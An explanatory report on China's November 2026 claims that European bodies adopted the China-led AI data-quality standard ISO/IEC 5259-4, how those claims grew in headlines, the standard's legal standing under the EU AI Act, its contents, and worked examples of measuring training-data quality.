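# Europe's adoption of a China-led international standard on AI data quality

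## What did China announce in November 2026?

On 24 November 2026, a speaker at a press conference held by China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the ministry-level body that oversees standards, said that "relevant EU institutions" had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, and that it had become an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in the EU. ISO/IEC 5259-4 is an international standard on AI data quality, published in July 2024, that sets out a process for managing the data an organisation uses to train and evaluate machine-learning systems. Chinese experts led the drafting. Two days after the press conference, another Chinese agency, the National Data Administration, described the adopters as European rather than EU and put the number of countries involved at more than 30.

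Both versions are based on a real event, in which European standards organisations adopted the text. Whether the adoption means what readers of the Chinese headlines would have understood depends on what a standard is, who can adopt one in Europe, and when one has legal effect in the EU.

### Standards, standards bodies and the AI Act

A technical standard is a document that records an agreed way of doing something, such as sizing a shipping container, testing a bicycle helmet or checking a dataset. The usual definition, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute's slides *SESEC VI Annex SACTC609 Data Standardization Report* (2025) take from a Chinese national standard, centers on "provisions for common and repeated use". A standard is not binding on its own, but it gains force when someone with power over a transaction refers to it, as when a buyer writes it into a contract or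 a parliament writes it into a law. Governments use such references deliberately. According to the same slides, China's premier, Li Qiang, told a State Council study session in October 2025 that industrial policy and public procurement should refer to voluntary standards more often.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose initials precede the standard's number, are non-governmental organisations in Geneva. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. IEC sets standards for electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee, SC 42, that writes the AI standards. *Fiche technique ai act standards*, from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, counts 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 more in development, and lists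 the 5259 series among the major ones. Experts from any member country can propose a project or edit a draft, but the text becomes a standard only when the national members vote for it.

CEN and CENELEC write European standards and can also adopt an ISO or IEC text as one. They are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries: the 27 EU states plus Britain, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and Türkiye. EU law recognises them and the European Commission orders standards from them, but they are not EU institutions.

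The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and reserves its strictest product requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets those requirements. Depending on the kind of system, the assessment is done by the provider (usually the company that developed it) or by an outside body. A standard on data quality is relevant because Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems.

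Some standards carry legal weight in such an assessment. The Commission described how they get it in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. The Commission asks for a standard from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI (the third recognised organisation, which deals mainly with telecommunications). It reviews the result and, if the review is favourable, publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The law then treats manufacturers who rely on that standard as compliant with the corresponding legislation. A standard that has not been through these steps may still be useful to a company, but it does not provide this legal benefit.

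### The press conference of 24 November

Most of the press conference had little to do with Europe. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's department of standards innovation, credited China with leading 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular industries. SAMR also described a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which China is developing with several other countries, as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Xinhua's Chinese-language story, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) by Wang Yueyang (王悦阳), reports that Sun offered the world "mature, replicable" Chinese solutions. Neither story mentions an adoption in Europe.

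That claim came from the second speaker, Fan Kefeng. It reached the public mainly through a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, which other outlets reprinted. Fan is a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which runs the secretariat of China's national AI standards committee, the domestic counterpart of SC 42. In December 2025, *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from SESEC, a European project that keeps a standards expert in China, stated that experts from that committee had led the development of six published international standards, including ISO/IEC 5259-4. Fan therefore knew the subject well and was also describing one of CESI's own successes.

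The fullest text of the statement is in the 新京报 (*Beijing News*) article *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026). Fan gave the Chinese title of the standard and said, in one sentence, that relevant EU institutions had adopted it, that it had become "an important technical reference" for AI compliance assessment in the EU, and that this showed China had played an important part in making international rules on data governance.

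The first assertion is wrong only in describing the adopters, CEN and CENELEC, as "EU" organisations, since seven of their 34 member countries are outside the EU. The Chinese term, 欧盟相关机构, can be translated equally well as "relevant EU institutions" or "relevant EU bodies". Its last word, *jigou*, covers almost any organisation, public or private, so it fits CEN and CENELEC well enough.

The second assertion is harder to test because its terms are loose. Fan used the phrase 合规评估, "compliance assessment", rather than 合格评定, the established Chinese term for conformity assessment. Fan's phrase could cover the formal procedure under the AI Act or a company's informal review of its own practices. A "technical reference" may be anything an assessor finds worth consulting. On a narrow reading, Fan did not claim that following the standard satisfies any legal requirement, and used none of the expressions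 that would have meant this, such as "harmonised standard" or "presumption of conformity". Readers who don't know those expressions are unlikely to notice their absence. The published reports also did not name a regulator, assessment body or company in Europe that uses the standard in this way.

Small changes in reporting made the assertion stronger. CCTV said in two consecutive clauses that European bodies adopted the standard and that it became a reference for assessment. In the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Fu Lili's (付丽丽) *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026) combines the two, reporting Fan as saying that relevant EU institutions adopted the standard *as* an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment. This wording implies that the Europeans themselves assigned the standard its role in compliance, but CEN and CENELEC only approved the text, without modification,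 as a European standard. Fu's article also gives the standard's number, ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024, which CCTV's sentence omits and which confirms the document's identity.

The context explains some of the emphasis. CCTV opened its report by asking how Chinese standards can connect with international ones while the country's AI companies expand abroad. It then covered 15 national AI standards that China has issued in foreign-language versions, including English, Khmer and Lao, and plans to translate 78 national standards into 12 languages. (These are different from Sun's 78 international standards.) The stated purpose of the 15 translations is to cut the certification costs of exporting Chinese computing power and large models. Alongside these measures, news of a European adoption sounds like a promise that firms already working to the Chinese-led standard would have done some of their European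 compliance work. Fan did not say this, and whether it is true depends on the standard's legal standing in the EU.

CCTV also reported that China has regular channels of communication with AI standardisation committees in ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), the EU and Russia, and that it has joint projects with Laos and Cambodia and a memorandum on standardisation with Russia. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, gave a keynote at a standards forum during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC (2026) presented the visit as strengthening engagement with China. China seems to have made the November announcement alone, without an accompanying statement from the Commission or from CEN and CENELEC.

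### The version of 26 November

Two days after the press conference, CCTV ran a second report, citing the National Data Administration, which is in charge of China's data policy. 第一财经 (Yicai) carried it as a news flash, *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026). The report said that "relevant European bodies" had adopted the standard and that it had become an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in more than 30 European countries. It added that the standard would be used in collecting and labelling training data and in judging its quality.

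The second version describes the adopters more accurately than the first. It correctly replaces "EU" with "European", and "more than 30" makes sense only as a count of the countries in CEN and CENELEC, because the EU has 27. But its claim about compliance is even less accurate than the first version's. The AI Act is EU law. Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye have standards bodies in CEN and CENELEC, but the Act is not part of their domestic law, although their companies must comply with it when selling in the EU. The National Data Administration presented the countries whose standards bodies belong to CEN and CENELEC as countries where the standard helps to assess AI compliance, but offered no evidence for this.

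The report's opening sentence credits Chinese experts with leading the standard, which agrees with SESEC's account. Its last sentence instead credits China's national data standardisation committee, working under the guidance of the National Data Administration. CCTV introduced that sentence with 据了解 ("it is understood"), so the agency itself may not have made the claim in those words.

The dates do not support this claim. According to the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), the data committee was founded in October 2024, three months after the standard was published. CESI had previously led a specialised team under the National Data Administration's guidance, but both the team and the administration date only from 2023, the team from October. International standards commonly take about three years from proposal to publication, so work on this one almost certainly began before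 the administration existed. The administration could have contributed to the last stages at most.

The mistake could be innocent. CESI houses the secretariats of both the AI committee and the data committee, so some of the same people may support both. CESI also lists the SC 42 working group on data among the international groups whose field the new data committee covers, so someone describing the standard in 2026 might well assign it to the committee now responsible for the subject. But the National Data Administration oversees the data committee and so had a reason to prefer that attribution. SESEC, which had no stake in which Chinese committee got the credit, attributed the standard to experts of the AI committee almost a year before the announcement.

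### How the headlines changed the claim

The *Beijing News* headline translates as "Market regulator: international standard on AI data quality, its drafting led by China, adopted by the EU". The Chinese headline drops four characters from Fan's wording, those for "relevant bodies", which is an ordinary way to shorten a headline. But when the subject is AI compliance, "adopted by the EU" suggests a legislative act or a Commission decision, and there had been neither.

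Other outlets ran the same headline that afternoon and evening. 每经网 (2026), the website of the *National Business Daily*, posted it 15 seconds after the *Beijing News*, and since both items drew on CCTV, the wording probably came from the broadcaster. 钛媒体 (TMTPost) followed within 20 minutes, changing only "our country" to "China", and 经济日报 (2026), the state-run *Economic Daily*, ran the original wording on the Sina portal by early evening. The *Beijing News* and TMTPost printed Fan's sentence with "relevant EU institutions" intact, so an attentive reader could correct the headline from the text. Readers of the *National Business Daily* item could not, because it included the paragraphs on translating Chinese standards but did not mention an adoption in Europe.

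The second version went through the same process faster. At 11:16 on 26 November, Yicai posted a flash whose headline called the standard an important technical reference for 30-odd European countries. At noon the technology site DoNews reported in *我国牵头AI训练数据国际标准获欧洲30余国采纳* (2026) that those countries had adopted the standard. An already imprecise claim had become a claim of adoption within 44 minutes. A notice below the DoNews item states that an AI model generated it, and the item is worthless as evidence about Europe. It also gives the date, 26 November 2026, just before mentioning the adoption, as though the adoption had happened that morning.

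The other outlets did not make that error, but none of them gave the date of the adoption, so their readers could still make it. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC approved the text on 18 May 2025, a year and a half before Fan spoke, and it became the European standard EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025. The standard would count as proof of compliance under the AI Act only if the Commission separately decided to cite it in the Official Journal.

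## What does the standard ask an organisation to do?

The process in ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers a dataset from the first statement of its purpose to its disposal. One clause deals only with labels, the answers that people attach to training examples. The organisation still makes the hardest decisions itself, such as how many errors are too many.

The document is 28 pages long, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a catalogue entry from the German standards body. Estonia's standards body sells the ISO/IEC text (2024) for 212.09 euros including tax. A free preview of ISO/IEC (2024) contains the introduction, scope, definitions and principles, and stops at the start of clause 6, the general framework. For the rest, only the contents list is free. Its headings show which subjects the standard covers, and its page numbers show roughly how much space each one gets, but the recommendations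 themselves are in the paid text.

### The six parts of the series

The standard is Part 4 of a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. ISO/IEC 5259-1 (2024) provides the concepts, terms and examples that the other parts build on, including a model of the data life cycle. ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024) contains a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting the results. ISO/IEC 5259-3 (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality across an organisation but doesn't give a detailed process. Part 4 supplies one that can meet those requirements. ISO/IEC 5259-5 (2025) gives governing bodies, such as company boards, a framework for overseeing the work. Part 6 is a technical report on visualising data quality. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists Part 6 as a committee draft, but it also lists Part 4 as awaiting publication, so the information probably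 dates from before July 2024.

An organisation can use Part 4 without most of the others. Part 4 lists Part 1 and two general ISO/IEC texts, on AI concepts and machine learning, as documents needed to apply it, but not Part 2 or Part 3. A company may therefore take its data quality measures from Part 2, another standard or its own engineers, so two companies could both follow Part 4 and measure quite different things.

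### What counts as good data

Part 1 defines data as good if they meet the organisation's requirements for a specified context. ISO 8000, an earlier series on data quality, also treats quality as conformance to stated requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the same data can therefore pass for one purpose and fail for another. For example, sharp, correctly marked X-rays of adults may be excellent data for building software that finds fractures in adults, but poor data for software used on children, whose bones are still growing.

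On this definition, nobody can judge a dataset until its purpose has been written down. Clause 5 therefore recommends that organisations define and document general principles for their data work, and names eight aspects to consider. The data should suit the task. The organisation should work from a model of the characteristics that matter, such as accuracy or completeness, measure the data against specified targets, and check at each stage that it is on course to meet them. It should consider whether the data are correct and hold up under testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to expose errors. It should also follow its own requirements on security, privacy, fairness and ethics, protect the people who do the work, and record the work's progress.

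The fairness clause is weaker than it may look because it refers to the organisation's own requirements. A company with a minimal fairness policy can satisfy the clause by following that policy. The clause on people is more unusual for a technical standard. It refers to the health and well-being of annotators, the workers who label data. Some of them spend their days looking at violent or abusive images to help train filters that recognise such material. A definition of quality that covered only the finished dataset would leave these workers out.

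### The general framework

Clause 6 turns the principles into a framework of four activities: data quality planning, data quality evaluation, data quality improvement, and validation of the process. The published preview ends after the first of the framework's possible outcomes, a data quality strategy. The final draft, which ISO/IEC (2024) circulated in March 2024, lists the rest: a plan; a set of requirements with a quality model, measures and targets; work products such as measurement results and failure reports; guidance on improving the process; and approval for using the data in the project. The principles in clause 5 are the same in both versions, so the list of outcomes probably did not change either.

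Together, the headings and outcomes suggest how the X-ray company would proceed. In planning, it decides which characteristics of the scans matter, how to measure them and what result is good enough. It might require that every scan carry the patient's age and that two radiologists agree on where the fracture is. In evaluation, it takes the measurements and records the failures, for example that one hospital delivered its scans without ages. In improvement, it acts on those findings and then measures again. It could ask the hospital for the missing ages, drop the scans, or collect more from elsewhere. The draft also mentions augmentation, which means making additional training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by rotating a scan slightly.

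Validation of the process concerns the procedure rather than the data. If the trained model fails on children because the records contain wrong ages, the company's checks missed an error they should have caught, and the company has to change the checks as well as correct the records. The last outcome, approval, makes someone responsible for deciding that the data are fit to use, which is useful if a customer or an inspector later asks who made that decision and on what evidence.

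An earlier standard, ISO 8000-61 (ISO, 2016), follows a similar pattern. It divides data quality work into planning, control, assurance and improvement, based on the "plan-do-check-act" cycle long familiar from manufacturing. Clause 6 of the newer standard has little room for detail. The passages on evaluation, improvement and validation all begin on page 6 and the next passage begins on page 7, so the three together take up about a page. Any detail the standard offers on machine learning must come from the clauses that follow.

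### From requirements to disposal

Clause 7 runs to about ten pages and describes six stages in the life of a dataset. The first two, data requirements and data planning, come before the organisation has any data. The X-ray company would specify what its scans must show and which patients they must represent, then work out where to get them, with whose permission and at what cost. In the acquisition stage, the organisation collects or buys the data, and in preparation it makes them usable for training. Provisioning means delivering the data to the people or systems that train and test the model. In practice, this usually includes setting some examples aside so that developers can test the model on data that were not used in training. In the last stage, decommissioning, the organisation retires the data when the project, a licence or a patient's consent ends.

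Preparation accounts for roughly six of the ten pages. One of its first topics is dataset composition, the mix of examples. A set of scans in which nearly every bone is broken would give a model few examples of healthy ones to learn from. Labelling and annotation have separate headings, although many engineers use the words interchangeably. Engineers who distinguish them use "label" for the answer the model should learn to give ("fracture") and "annotation" for any descriptive information attached to the data, such as the outline of the broken bone. The annotation terms defined in the standard include several that are typical of work with images: the bounding box, a rectangle around an object; segmentation, the separation of an object from its surroundings; and the key-point, a point of interest on an object. The standard also defines stand-off annotation, which is kept in a separate file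 so that the original data stay unchanged. It is equally relevant to text.

The organisation then uses the general framework to assess and improve the prepared data. Improvement gets more space than any other part of preparation, starting on page 13, with the next topic on page 15. That next topic is de-identification, which means removing or masking details that reveal who a person is. Under the standard's definitions, a "data originator" is the party that created the data, but it may have collected information about other people, who can also have rights in the dataset. For example, a hospital that provides scans is a data originator, and its patients can have rights in the data too.

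The last heading in preparation is encoding, which puts data into a form that software can process. Machine-learning engineers often use the word for turning categories into numbers. The list of abbreviations, which includes the file formats JSON and XML and the image and video groups behind JPEG and MPEG, suggests that the standard may also deal with storage formats. (The list misspells JPEG as "JPEC", and since Europe took over the text without modification, the European standard has the same mistake.)

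An organisation need not do the work in the order of these headings. De-identification comes after labelling in the contents list, but a hospital would normally remove patients' names before sending scans to an outside labelling firm.

Clause 9 then takes a single page to divide the responsibility among six roles: data planner, originator, collector, engineer, holder and user. In a small company one person might fill several of these roles, while a large project could spread them over several firms and countries. Naming the roles is most useful in a large project, because the data user may be the only party who can see an error in a label, and then needs to know which of the others can correct it.

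### What changes with the kind of learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the model looks for structure in the data, such as by grouping customers with similar habits. Semi-supervised learning combines a small number of labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

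Different faults in the data affect these methods. A supervised model learns directly from any wrong labels. An unsupervised model uses no labels, but if half the customer records are duplicates, the groups it finds will reflect the duplication. A common technique in semi-supervised learning is to start from the few examples that people have labelled and let the model label the rest, so an early mistake can spread through the whole set. The standard gives supervised, unsupervised and semi-supervised learning separate headings under both preparation and provisioning. Clause 10 then goes through all six stages again for semi-supervised learning in about a page, so it can add only a few lines on each. This fits the introduction's description of the clause as "additional considerations".

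Clause 11, which covers reinforcement learning, is of similar length and is the only one with a heading for data recording. The heading is there because a system that learns this way produces its training data by acting, so the data cannot be checked in advance as a folder of scans can. For a robot learning to grasp objects, the data consist of what it sensed, what it did and what reward it received. If the recording omits some of the failed attempts, the remaining data will make the robot's methods look better than they are.

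The final clause covers analytics, the use of data to find patterns and inform decisions, whether or not a model learns from the data. It has headings on loading, storing, cleaning, transforming and aggregating data, and is longer than the clauses on semi-supervised and reinforcement learning combined.

### Labelling

The document nevertheless centres on supervised learning. Even the scope describes its guidance on supervised learning in terms of labelling. The introduction gives a commercial reason, calling accurately labelled data one of the AI industry's most important resources and arguing that the market for labelling services and tools is now mature enough to need international standards. Older guidance was of little help with labelling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that DAMA-DMBOK, a widely used data management handbook, predates the AI era and does not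 cover label quality.

Practitioners also have reason to want such guidance. Collecting and labelling data often delays the deployment of machine-learning applications, according to the literature review in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), which reports a survey in Europe. *Ensure Data Labelling is Performed in a Strictly Controlled Process*, an entry in SE-ML's catalogue of engineering practices, ranks control over labelling as a basic practice because incorrect labels introduce noise and the volume of data makes labelling difficult.

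Clause 8 covers data labelling in four pages, divided into principles, methods and process. The list of methods is in the paid text, but IBM's *What is data labeling?* outlines the usual choices. A company can have its own experts label the data, which tends to be accurate but slow. It can generate new, already labelled data from existing datasets, which takes more computing power. Or it can write scripts that assign labels automatically. The standard also defines outsourcing, so it evidently allows for outside contractors.

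The process has eight headings, which the X-ray company might apply as follows. It first writes a labelling specification that defines what counts as a fracture, how to mark it, and what to do when a scan is too blurred to tell. The company then assigns roles, for instance by having junior doctors draw the boxes and a senior radiologist resolve disagreements. It chooses a tool or platform, divides the scans into tasks and gives the tasks to suitable people. While they work, it monitors the process, perhaps by mixing in a few scans whose answers it already knows. Afterwards it checks the results and sends faulty ones back for revision.

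The specification has the greatest effect on the steps that follow. If it doesn't define whether a hairline crack counts as a fracture, two careful doctors will label the same scan differently, and checking their labels won't settle the difference because neither doctor made a mistake. Revising the results is therefore also an opportunity to revise the specification.

### Requirements, recommendations and thresholds

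In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. In the free pages of Part 4, the clauses addressed to organisations use "should" and "can" but never "shall". Organisations *should* define and document their principles, and the outcomes of the framework *can* include a plan or an approval. The scope also describes the content as guidance.

The paid clauses of Part 4 may be stricter, since the scope of Part 5 refers to "process requirements" according to Part 4, but that could simply be loose wording. Part 3 is clearer, because its title includes the word "requirements" and it covers a management system, which ISO/IEC presents as a way to make data reliable and auditable. An auditor can find a breach only of a requirement, so if Part 4 contains only recommendations, a company that skips one has not violated the standard. A company's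 statement that it "follows ISO/IEC 5259-4" would then mean little until the company shows which recommendations it followed and how.

The free pages also contain no numerical thresholds, only a reference to "specified targets". The definition of data quality makes a universal number unlikely. An error rate of two per cent might be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photos and unacceptable in one that reads X-rays. Any figures in the paid clauses are more likely to be examples than limits for all users.

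The list of abbreviations does, however, include AQL, for "acceptance quality limit". The term comes from industrial sampling, where it means the highest average rate of defects that a buyer will tolerate over a series of deliveries. It fits most naturally in the standard's passage on checking labelling results. Suppose the X-ray company receives labels in large batches from a contractor, sets its limit at one per cent and cannot afford to check every label. It draws 200 at random and accepts the batch if no more than five are wrong. A batch with one per cent of its labels wrong will pass about 98 times in 100, while one with five per cent wrong will pass only about 6 times in 100. Sampling of this kind gives a company reasonable protection at low cost, but the company must first choose the limit, and the free text contains no guidance on how to do so.

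The standard is also neutral about technology. Its scope excludes defining "specific services, platforms or tools". One heading in clause 8 concerns labelling tools, but that passage presumably describes what a tool should be able to do. A European company can follow the standard without buying Chinese software. It is also unlikely to need a patent licence, because when the standard was published, ISO and IEC had not been notified of any patent that might be needed to implement it.

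### How well it fits large language models

The X-ray example suits the standard because it has a defined task, a limited number of images and experts who know the right answers. A large language model, by contrast, is first trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In this phase, called pretraining, it learns to predict how each passage continues. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whatever comes next in the passage.

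The free pages do not mention generative AI or pretraining, but they do not exclude either, since the scope covers unsupervised learning and organisations of every type and size. A developer could apply the six stages of clause 7 to a web corpus, and composition, assessment and de-identification would be as relevant as they are for scans. Most of clause 8 would be of no use in pretraining.

Checking the data is harder. *Generative KI für TA* (2025), a German paper on generative AI in technology assessment, lists the usual defects of internet data: machine-generated material, repeated passages and contradictions, especially about recent social developments. It adds that checking datasets of this size for factual accuracy is practically impossible. Software can find and remove most repeated passages, but it cannot find every false statement, and the company cannot hire enough people to do so.

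Developers therefore let software estimate quality. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes several such methods. One has a trained language model rate individual samples. Another calculates readability, document length and information density. A third measures the effects of cutting text into blocks of equal length for training: how much of each block is padding, how much text the cuts remove, and how often a block joins unrelated pieces. Any of these could serve as the evaluation step in Part 4, because the framework does not prescribe a method. But they measure properties that tend to accompany good text, so a well-written page full of errors would score highly on most of them.

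Even for ordinary databases, the standards don't fully specify how to apply them. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) gives the example of ISO/IEC 25024, an older standard that defines a measure of accuracy but not how to decide whether a given value is accurate. The paper sorts the measures in that standard and in the 5259 series into those that software can calculate alone and those that need parameters or knowledge of the field. A radiologist can supply that knowledge for X-rays, but no single expert could do so for a web corpus, which covers so many fields.

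The definition of quality is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because it depends on a specified context and the model is meant for almost any context. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of language models that write computer code, recommends choosing the mix of training data according to where developers intend to use the model, rather than seeking one universal balance. A company building a coding assistant can do this, for instance by adding examples in less common programming languages, which are scarce in most collections. The developer of a general chatbot can specify its context only in broad terms, so the resulting requirements exclude very little data.

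The same review offers the best argument for using a process like Part 4's anyway. Developers can audit, filter, balance and version their data before training. When a model produces faulty code, the review recommends looking for the cause in the data as well as in the model and the surrounding software. To trace a fault to the data, developers need to know which version they used and what they had filtered out, and they can document both without verifying every page.

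The standard fits the data used after pretraining better. Developers commonly train the model further on sample answers that people have written, or on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Those people need clear instructions, someone has to check samples of their work, and disagreements among them may reveal a fault in the instructions. These matters all fall within the subject of clause 8. A company that adapts a general model to sort job applications could also apply the standard to its own examples, but it usually could not apply it to the pretraining data, which another company collected and may not disclose.

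## How is the quality of training data measured, and how much does it matter?

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 5259-4 still has to decide what to measure. Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics it can choose from. Fourteen, including accuracy, completeness and consistency, come from ISO/IEC 25012, an older standard on data in computer systems. Part 2 adds the other nine, including balance, diversity and representativeness, for analytics and machine learning.

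Machine learning needs the additions because a dataset can be bad even if every item in it is good. For example, a collection of correctly labelled X-rays can still leave out a group of patients. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) separates characteristics that apply to data in any field, such as completeness, from those that describe a dataset as a whole, such as representativeness.

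### Characteristics and formulas

Most of the measures in Part 2 are ratios, as *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* explains. They divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. The table gives a simple formula for each characteristic used below. The formulas for accuracy, completeness, consistency and duplicates follow ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a free technical report that cites ISO/IEC 5259-4 for a definition of data integrity. The formulas for balance and representativeness are simplified for illustration, and the official ones may differ.

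| Characteristic | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values match the truth | Error rate = wrong values ÷ values checked |
| Completeness | Required values are present | Values present ÷ (records × required fields) |
| Consistency | Values do not contradict each other | Records that satisfy the rules ÷ records checked |
| Balance | Categories are of similar size | Smallest category ÷ largest category |
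| Representativeness | The data reflect the cases the system is meant for | Group's share of the data ÷ group's share of the target population |
| Similarity (here, duplicates) | Examples are not copies of each other | (Records − distinct records) ÷ records |

The arithmetic is easy, but accuracy is hard to measure because someone has to know the correct values. Part 2 distinguishes syntactic from semantic accuracy. Software can find a syntactic error, such as the label "fractrue", by checking a list of permitted labels. Finding a semantic error, such as the label "fracture" on a scan of a healthy bone, takes someone who can read the scan.

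*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* tested how well software can measure data quality. The researchers took a table of 1,000 hospital records that is a common benchmark for data cleaning, and damaged up to half the values in the affected columns. When they introduced misspellings, the score for syntactic accuracy fell by 0.488 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced values with other valid values from the same column, it fell by only 0.004. A second measure, in which a language model judged whether each value was right, fell by 0.567 after the same replacements. The researchers left this measure out of their next experiment because a single pass over the table there would have taken about 33 million requests to the model.

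Checks that take less work can miss serious errors. ETSI's report rates the readings of one temperature sensor in a simulated jet engine as 100% accurate because all 192 lie within three standard deviations of their own average. A sensor that always read one degree too high would pass the same check.

Completeness is easier to calculate, but the result depends on what one counts. ETSI gives the example of a log of five pump readings with five required fields each. Three of the 25 values are missing, so the log is 88% complete. But the missing values are in three different records, so only 40% of the records are complete, and a developer whose software discards incomplete records would lose three of the five readings. The measured share of duplicates similarly depends on which field is compared. ETSI finds that 40% of the records in a small customer table are duplicates when it compares national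 identity numbers. Comparing email addresses instead would have given 20%.

Consistency is a weaker property than accuracy. In another of ETSI's examples, a shop lists a computer mouse with a regular price of 25 euros and a discounted price of 30, so at least one of the prices must be wrong. If the shop had entered the same wrong price everywhere, the data would be consistent but still inaccurate.

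Balance and representativeness can conflict. If 1% of patients have a disease, a dataset in which half of them have it is balanced but not representative. A developer may want a balanced set for training, so that the training data includes enough examples of the disease, and a representative one for testing, so that the score reflects real use. Assessing representativeness, which Article 10 of the AI Act also mentions, requires a judgement about the future, because the final draft of Part 2, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in July 2024, defines the target population as the one to which the project's inferences are meant to apply. Only the developer can decide which population that is, so *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* lists representativeness among the measures that software cannot calculate without expert judgement.

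The names of measures can also mislead. ETSI calculates "coverage" as the number of required categories present in the data divided by the number required, so a dataset with a single patient over 65 covers that age group. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024), a review of the medical literature, uses the same word for a stricter requirement, that each relevant subset be varied and balanced in itself. ETSI's measure of "representation bias" compares how often two groups receive a favourable outcome, not their shares of the data. In ETSI's example, 100 people from each group apply for a job, and 80 from one group and 56 from the other get an interview. The ratio of 0.70 counts as a sign of bias even though the groups are equally large.

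### An illustration with 10,000 scans

Suppose the X-ray company has 10,000 labelled scans for software that finds fractures in adults. All the figures in this example are invented.

A senior radiologist checks 500 labels chosen at random from a dataset of 10,000 and finds 20 wrong, an error rate of 4%. Another sample would probably have given a slightly different rate. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this variation, runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. The best estimate for the whole dataset is therefore 400 wrong labels, but anything from about 260 to 610 is plausible.

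The type of error matters as much as the number of errors. Missed fractures teach software trained on these labels to overlook fractures. Suppose 100 of the 500 labels read "fracture" and 20 of the 500 are wrong, an error rate of 4%. If all 20 errors are fractures that the labeller missed, the sample contains 120 real fractures, and one in six has the wrong label. If all 20 are false alarms, every real fracture has the right label.

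The company also has two doctors label the same scans independently. They agree on 92% of them, which sounds impressive, but two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each doctor marks 20% of the scans as fractures. By chance, both would say "fracture" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the scans and "no fracture" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so pₑ is 68%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

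Two doctors with a kappa of 0.75 can still disagree often about fractures. In this example, both see a fracture on 16% of the scans and only one does on a further 8%, so they agree on only two thirds of the scans that either marked as a fracture. Most of their 92% overall agreement comes from scans where neither saw a fracture. A high kappa also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two doctors who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistake.

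People over 65 make up 12% of the scans but 30% of the intended patients. Their representativeness ratio is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4, so the dataset has less than half as many of them as it should. To measure balance, the company divides the 20% of scans labelled as fractures by the 80% labelled as healthy and gets 0.25. Whether that is a problem depends on the model and on how common fractures are among the patients.

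*A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) reports an evaluation of public datasets that found notable differences in label quality by gender and age. The company should check whether its label errors are concentrated among older patients, but its audit is too small for that. About 60 of the 500 scans would come from people over 65. If six of those had wrong labels, the group's estimated error rate would be 10%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. A separate sample of older patients would give a clearer answer.

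### From the results to a decision

The company can follow the standard's cycle of planning, evaluation, improvement and validation when dealing with these numbers. Suppose it set a limit of 5% for wrong labels during planning. In evaluation, it estimates that 4% are wrong, with an interval that extends to 6.1%. The labels pass if the company compares its best estimate with the limit, but fail if it wants to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below the limit.

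Both rules are compatible with what ISO/IEC published. According to the final draft of Part 2, the organisation selects the characteristics and measures, and its acceptance criteria can be quantitative or qualitative. The company could set no numerical limit and ask the radiologist whether the labels are good enough. It could also check more labels. If it found the same 4% in a sample of 2,000, the interval would run from about 3.2% to just under 5%, and the labels would pass under both rules.

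Correcting the 20 errors found in the audit would barely improve the dataset, because about 380 others probably remain among the 9,500 unchecked labels. If both doctors have labelled the whole dataset, the company could send the 800 scans on which they disagree to a third doctor. This would be much cheaper than relabelling everything, but it would miss the scans on which both made the same mistake.

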